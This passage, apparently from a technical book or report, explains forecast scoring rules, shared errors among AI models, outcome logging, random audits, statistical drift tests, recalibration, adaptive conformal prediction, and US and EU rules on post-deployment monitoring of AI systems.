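Suppose 60% of respondents think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect 80% to agree with them. The other 40% know it isn't, but expect 70% to make the mistake. The predicted share for the correct answer is about 24%. Its actual share is 40%, so it scores 0.53, while the popular wrong answer scores −0.23. The theory assumes a large group with shared prior beliefs, in which people with the same opinion also make the same predictions about others. Even under these assumptions, the scoring rewards honest opinions, which are not always correct.

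Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, rewards forecasters for accurately predicting the median forecast of a separate group of skilled forecasters. The researchers used it for questions such as how public health policies would affect deaths from COVID-19, where nobody can observe what would have happened under a different policy. If each group expects the other to look for the truth, its own best estimate is usually also its best guess of the other group's median. This fails when a forecaster knows something the others don't. Someone who has good private evidence for a 30% risk, but expects the other group to say 10%, gets a better score by saying 10%.

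Self-resolving prediction markets, proposed in 2023 by Siddarth Srinivasan, Karger and Yiling Chen, reduce this problem by letting forecasters learn from each other. Each forecaster sees all earlier forecasts before making their own. After each forecast, a lottery decides whether the market closes. The final forecast serves as the outcome for scoring most of the earlier ones, while the last few forecasters receive a fixed payment.

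This works if the final forecaster is honest and has all the earlier information as well as some of their own. Suppose an early forecaster believes p and reports q, and the final forecast is r. The early forecaster doesn't know r, but its expected value is p, since new evidence is as likely to be good news as bad, on balance. With a squared penalty,

expected value of (q − r)² = (q − p)² + variance of r

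which is lowest when q = p, as in the proof that the Brier score is proper. (The actual market uses a logarithmic score.) But if early forecasters expect the final forecast to be 10 points too high, they do best to add 10 points to their own.

### When models share an error

AI models are particularly likely to break the assumption that forecasters bring independent information. Developers train them on much of the same text, and sometimes on other models' output. A false claim that appears on thousands of websites can mislead all the models, and forecasting systems that read the same market price will tend to agree even if the price is wrong.

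Suppose two models each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of questions, and 94% of the answers they agree on are right. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every question, and only 80% of those answers are right. An operator who chose the pair that agreed more often would therefore choose the pair whose agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right.

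Suppose ten models have learned from the same misleading sources to give 90% to events that happen 60% of the time. In a self-resolving market, the first nine forecasts would match the final one exactly, so the models would seem perfect, but all ten would be overconfident by 30 points. Adding ten more models with the same training data wouldn't reveal the error.

Models from different developers, or with access to different evidence, may share fewer errors, but they can still draw on the same websites. To measure how often two models are wrong together, an operator needs questions whose outcomes are known.

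## How to build outcome feedback into a deployment

Most deployments return few usable outcomes unless the operator plans for them before launch. Suppose a repair company uses an AI model to estimate, from a customer's description of a broken washing machine, the probability that the pump is faulty. Feedback for this model takes seven steps:

1. Define the event and its deadline. "The pump is the problem" is too vague. "The pump fails the technician's test", with a deadline of 60 days, has a clear answer. The company must also decide what to do about machines that nobody tests. Counting them as working pumps would make the model look overconfident, so they should go into the log as missing, with the reason.
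2. Store the prediction before anyone knows the outcome. The log needs the probability that the technician saw, the model version, the inputs as they stood at the time, and the action that followed. The action matters because a technician who arrives with a new pump may fit it without testing the old one and report a faulty pump.
3. Link the outcome to the prediction with a stable identifier. Each prediction gets its own number, which the technician enters in the repair report. A customer's name won't do, since one customer may own two machines or ask twice about the same one.
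4. Wait until a whole cohort has matured. A cohort is all the predictions from one period, such as March. With a 60-day deadline, the March cohort matures on 30 May, plus a few days for late reports.
5. Test the calibration of the matured cohort, both overall and for important groups such as each brand of machine.
6. Recalibrate if the gap is large enough to matter, and check the correction on a later cohort.
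7. Record what changed, when, and which outcomes justified it. Without this record, the next reliability table will mix corrected and uncorrected forecasts.

If a prediction can change the outcome, as a sepsis alarm can, the operator also needs cases from silent running or randomised access.

Some systems skip the last four steps and update themselves after every outcome. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, object that the model then changes constantly. This makes it hard to find out which version made a mistake, and the updates may reflect random noise.

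### Why the first outcomes mislead

Suppose the model gave 1,000 machines in the March cohort an 80% chance of a faulty pump, and exactly 800 pumps are faulty. Technicians visit most customers within a week, but machines with puzzling symptoms go to a workshop, which can take two months:

| | Machines | Faulty pumps | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested within a week | 600 | 570 | 95% |
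| Tested later | 400 | 230 | 57.5% |
| Whole cohort | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

An operator who scored the model after a week would think it was underconfident and raise its 80% forecasts to 95%. The forecasts for the next cohort would then be 15 points too high.

Grouping cases by the date of the test instead of the date of the prediction doesn't reliably solve the problem. If the next cohort is twice as large, its 1,200 quick tests will arrive with the 400 slow ones from March. Of these 1,600 pumps, 1,370 are faulty, or about 86%. A growing business will therefore make the model look underconfident even if the machines haven't changed.

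While a cohort matures, the operator can still watch for trouble by comparing it with earlier cohorts at the same age. If 95% of first-week tests usually find a faulty pump and this month only 85% do, something has probably changed. Guan and colleagues also describe monitoring without outcomes, which compares the model's recent outputs with earlier ones. If the number of forecasts above 80% suddenly doubles, that can't show whether the model is wrong, but it is a good reason to check some cases early.

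### Random audits

Many outcomes exist but reach nobody who records them. Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 answers with 95% confidence. The operator can choose 1,000 of them at random and pay experts to check them. If 950 are right, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) ≈ 1.4 percentage points

so the accuracy of all 100,000 answers is probably between 93.6% and 96.4%. The margin would be almost the same for a million answers, because it depends on the size of the sample.

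User complaints can't provide such an estimate, because the operator doesn't know what share of mistakes users notice and report. If an assistant gives 100,000 answers and 200 users complain about wrong ones, its accuracy could be 95% (users reported 4% of 5,000 wrong answers) or 80% (they reported 1% of 20,000). Collecting complaints for longer doesn't reveal the share that users report.

The audit works only if software picks the answers at random and experts check every answer it picks. If they find 910 right and 40 wrong but can't decide about the other 50, the sample's accuracy could be anywhere from 91% to 96%, before allowing for sampling error. The experts also shouldn't see the model's stated confidence, which could sway them in doubtful cases.

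Audits are expensive. At 15 minutes per answer, 1,000 answers take 250 hours, and halving the margin of error takes four times as many. It therefore makes sense to check more of the answers that could do the most harm. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 answers concern doses of medicine. A simple random sample of 1,000 would include only about 50 of them. The operator instead checks 500 answers about doses and 500 others:

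| | All answers | Checked | Right | Accuracy | Each checked answer represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doses | 5,000 | 500 | 425 | 85% | 10 answers |
| Everything else | 95,000 | 500 | 480 | 96% | 190 answers |

The raw accuracy of the sample is 90.5%, which is too low because half of the sample concerns doses. Weighting each answer by the number it represents gives

(425 × 10 + 480 × 190) / 100,000 ≈ 95.5%

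The assistant is close to calibrated overall but overconfident by 10 points about doses. Oversampling reduces the standard error for doses from about 5 points to 1.6, but raises the standard error of the overall figure from 0.7 points to 0.8.

Dolin and colleagues suggest sending experts the cases about which the model is most uncertain, because it often performs worst on them. This can reveal a decline sooner, but estimating calibration from such a sample requires the same weighting. Every answer must also have some chance of selection, or the audit itself will have a selective labels problem.

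### Testing without constant false alarms

Dolin and colleagues propose treating monitoring as a set of statistical tests of whether the data have changed since before deployment, whether performance has fallen by more than a chosen margin, and whether performance is below a fixed minimum. They write about medical prediction models, but the tests also suit the repair company.

The margin separates changes that matter from those that are only detectable. Suppose the company tolerates an error of 5 percentage points, and 288 of 400 pumps given an 80% chance of being faulty turn out to be faulty (72%). A count this low would almost never occur if the model were calibrated, so the company has strong evidence that the model is overconfident. But if the true frequency were 75%, which is just tolerable, a count this low would occur about 9% of the time, so the evidence that the error exceeds 5 points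 is weak.

Dolin and colleagues also recommend the margin test for showing that performance has held up. This is risky, because a test with few outcomes rarely raises an alarm even when performance has fallen. To show that the model is still good enough, the company should instead assume that the true frequency is 75% or lower and check whether the outcomes rule that out. If 80 out of 100 pumps are faulty, they don't, because at a true frequency of 75% there would be about a 15% chance of finding at least 80. If 320 out of 400 are faulty, they do, because the chance of finding at least that many would be about 1%.

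Testing only the inputs is easier, but it would miss a switch to sturdier pumps, which makes the same symptoms less likely to mean a faulty pump. Dolin and colleagues include a test for this kind of change, but it requires outcomes. They regard the shortage of outcomes as an open problem and discuss proxies such as billing codes, which can become less reliable over time.

Repeated testing creates false alarms. If the company tests 20 brands every month, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a month is

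1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

and the company can expect about 12 a year. Staff who investigate them and find nothing may start to ignore real ones. Lowering the limit for each test to 0.25% keeps the monthly chance of any false alarm below 5%, but the tests will then take longer to detect real problems. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that instead limit the expected share of alarms that are false, even as new tests keep arriving.

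Some of these methods use e-values, which work like the bets against incoherent models. To test the 80% forecasts, an imaginary bettor starts with $1 and bets that the true frequency is 70%. Each faulty pump multiplies the money by 0.7/0.8 = 0.875, and each working pump multiplies it by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. If the model is calibrated, the average multiplier is

0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1

so the bettor can't expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The operator can therefore look at the total after every outcome and raise the alarm at $20. If only 70% of the pumps are faulty, this typically takes a little over 100 outcomes. The outcomes should enter in the order of the predictions, because otherwise the quick cases will distort the total.

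### Logistic recalibration

Once a test has found a large enough error, the operator can correct it with two numbers. Logistic recalibration converts each stated probability p to a corrected one, p′, by the formula

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = a + b × ln(p/(1 − p))

The intercept a raises or lowers all forecasts, and the slope b spreads them out or draws them together. In terms of odds, the formula raises the original odds to the power b and multiplies the result by eᵃ. Alur and colleagues' correction for cautious forecasts has an intercept of 0 and a slope of √3.

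Suppose a matured cohort contains 450 pump forecasts:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Faulty pumps | Observed frequency | Intercept only | Intercept and slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 150 | 30 | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 50% | 150 | 50 | 33% | 30% | 33% |
| 80% | 150 | 75 | 50% | 63% | 50% |

The average forecast is 50%, but only 34% of the pumps are faulty. The operator first keeps the slope at 1 and finds the intercept that lowers the average forecast to 34%. This intercept is −0.84, which multiplies all the odds by 0.43. For example, a forecast of 80% has odds of 4, which fall to 1.73, so the new forecast is 63%. The ECE falls from 0.16 to 0.09, but the low forecasts are now too low and the high ones are still too high.

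The operator then fits the slope and intercept together. The best slope is 0.5, which takes the square root of the odds, and the intercept becomes −0.69, which halves the result. An 80% forecast has odds of 4, so the corrected odds are half of 2, or 1, which is a probability of 50%. The ECE on this cohort is now zero, but only because these invented numbers fit the formula exactly. Real data would leave some error, and software would choose the slope and intercept with the best average logarithmic score.

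Fitting only the intercept is safer when there are few outcomes, because a slope estimated from a small sample can easily be wrong. The formula can't correct forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%, because their log-odds are infinite.

### How often to recalibrate

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared update schedules on 1.35 million loans. They trained a model to predict default on loans made before 2010 and tested it on each year's loans from 2010 to 2018. They defined volatility as the average absolute year-to-year change in AUC plus the average absolute year-to-year change in ECE. They assumed that a recalibration costs 1 unit and retraining costs 5.

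| Schedule | Average AUC | Average ECE | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Update when triggered | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

Yearly recalibration improved the ECE on average but made it less steady. It hardly affected the AUC, so nearly all the extra volatility came from the ECE. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that their method, isotonic regression, overfitted noise. It fits a curve that can have many steps, whereas logistic recalibration adjusts only two numbers. But the dataset averages more than 100,000 loans a year, so sampling noise probably doesn't explain all of the volatility. The default rate may also have changed from year to year, which would make last year's correction wrong for this year's loans.

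The triggered schedule compares each year's loans with those of recent years. It does nothing after a small change, recalibrates after a moderate one if the ECE is high, and retrains after a large one. Over the nine years it retrained once and recalibrated twice. (The cost of 12 seems to include 5 for an initial training.) The triggered schedule had the lowest volatility, but its average ECE was hardly better than with no updates. A version with only one recalibration had a better average ECE (0.026) but higher volatility (0.035). Calibration can be stable and still poor, so volatility shouldn't be an operator's only target.

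The differences in volatility are uncertain because they are based on only nine years of results. The 95% interval for volatility is 0.033 to 0.078 without updates and 0.036 to 0.118 with yearly recalibration. The researchers also chose the triggers using results from the same nine years, which favours the trigger-based schedule. A real lender couldn't have followed the yearly schedules exactly, because in January nobody knows which of December's loans will default.

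Retraining was the only update that improved discrimination much, but it cost five times as much as recalibration. A reasonable compromise is to test every matured cohort, recalibrate when the error clearly exceeds the margin, and retrain when discrimination has fallen.

### Adaptive conformal prediction

An operator who predicts a quantity, such as the number of days a repair will take, may want intervals that contain the true value 90% of the time. Conformal prediction builds these intervals from past errors. If 90% of recent repairs took between two days less and five days more than predicted, the next interval runs from two days below the prediction to five days above it.

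The adaptive version, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, also changes the target after every outcome. Write α for the desired share of misses (10%), αₜ for the share the method currently aims at, and errₜ for the latest result, 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. Then

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where γ sets the speed of adjustment. With γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the target from 10% to 5.5%, which widens the next interval. A hit raises it to 10.5%, which narrows the interval slightly. This resembles the method for AI weather forecasts, which changes the width directly.

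The adjustments keep the long-run share of misses close to 10%, however the data change. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, work out what happens when each outcome arrives τ steps after its prediction. The method then splits into τ separate sequences. With a delay of five steps, for example, the outcome of prediction 1 adjusts prediction 6, which adjusts prediction 11, while prediction 2 belongs to another sequence. Each sequence has to correct its own errors, so the guarantee is weaker. If every sequence starts at 10%, the share of misses over T predictions differs from 10% by at most

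τ × (0.9/γ + 1) / T

With γ = 0.05 and 1,000 predictions, the limit on the error is 1.9 percentage points for a delay of one step and 19 points for a delay of ten. With the ten-step delay, it takes 10,000 predictions to lower the limit to 1.9 points. These limits are for the worst case, and the actual error is usually smaller.

The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so misses can cluster in a bad month. It also doesn't ensure that the intervals are useful. When the target falls below zero, the interval includes every possible number, and when it rises above one, the interval is empty. An operator should therefore also report the width of the intervals.

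How much a delay hurts depends on how long past errors stay informative. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the time it takes for the correlation between errors to fall to 37%. If that takes 20 days and outcomes arrive after 60, the ratio is 3 and only 5% of the correlation remains, so the latest outcome gives little information about today's errors. In simulations, the ratio predicted performance well when errors were correlated over time. It was less useful when only the size of the errors varied over time or when conditions switched between states.

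Missing outcomes are worse than late ones because the method can't correct for outcomes it never receives. Suppose outcomes arrive for 600 of 1,000 repairs, and 60 of these fall outside their intervals, the intended 10%. If 100 of the other 400 also fall outside because those repairs were harder to predict, the true miss rate is 16%. El Halabi and Brandt assume that every outcome eventually arrives. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) proves a long-run result for a related method that allows delays up to a fixed maximum.

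### Who has to collect the outcomes

US policy on monitoring medical AI consists mostly of recommendations. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes draft guidance from January 2025, in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised that manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring performance after sale. Dolin and colleagues cite a 2024 review that found such a plan for only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools.

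In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA acknowledges that many AI devices are evaluated mainly through retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions. The agency asked how companies monitor devices in use, but proposed no rules. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which covers monitoring among other topics (FDA, 2026). The discussion paper received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI is among the agency's priorities for new guidance in fiscal 2027.

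The FDA also lacks a central system for tracking the more than 1,600 AI devices it has authorised. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that the agency has now commissioned one.

US manufacturers can, however, get approval for recalibration in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes "predetermined change control plans", which let a manufacturer make certain planned changes without a new submission as long as the device remains safe and effective. A plan could specify, for example, how many outcomes the manufacturer must collect before recalibrating and how large the change may be.

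Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems (usually the developers) to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime. The official text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, allows the data to come from deployers (organisations that use the system) or other sources. It doesn't mention calibration or require the data to include outcomes, and it exempts sensitive operational data held by police forces that use such systems.

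The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation did not postpone Article 72, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* treats it as applicable since 2 August 2026. But the monitoring is meant to check compliance with the postponed requirements, so it is unclear how much providers must do before those requirements apply. The European Commission can no longer impose a binding template for monitoring plans, but it must publish guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027.

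Article 26 will also place duties on deployers, starting on the same two postponed dates, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. According to the AI Act Service Desk's summary in *Article 26*, deployers must monitor the system, inform the provider of risks and incidents, and keep logs for at least six months. Six months is too short for many predictions. A bank that forecasts default within a year but deletes its logs after six months will lose each forecast before the year it covers ends.

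### When the customer holds the outcomes

The developer often holds the model and its predictions, while the customer holds the outcomes. A hospital may be unwilling or unable to send patient records to a software company, but the developer can check and recalibrate the model without them. The developer attaches a random number to each prediction, and the hospital stores the outcome under that number. The hospital then fills in the reliability table and sends back only the number of predictions and events in each row. These totals are enough to fit the intercept and the slope.

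Even totals can reveal private information. If only one patient received a 97% forecast, anyone who knows who that patient was can learn the outcome from that row of the table. The hospital can avoid this by merging rows that have few patients before it sends the table.

Checking calibration for separate ethnic groups requires more sensitive data. The European Union's 2026 regulation allows providers and deployers to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be effective. They may not share the data with other parties and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. A hospital that can't share its patients' ethnicity with the developer would therefore have to run this check itself.

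Combining tables from many customers gathers outcomes faster but can hide errors at individual customers, just as a forecast can be calibrated across a whole court but miscalibrated for each judge. To correct these errors, the developer can fit one slope to all the outcomes and a separate intercept for each customer, which requires far fewer outcomes per customer than a full local correction.

The contract should settle who pays for collecting outcomes, since the customer does most of the work and the developer gets much of the benefit. It should also require the developer to announce model updates. If the customer has stored the inputs, the developer can then run the new version on matured cohorts and fit a new correction before the switch. Weather services test new models on past dates in the same way. In a hospital, however, the stored outcomes reflect treatments that doctors chose with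 the old model's help, so the new version must also run for a period without showing doctors its predictions.
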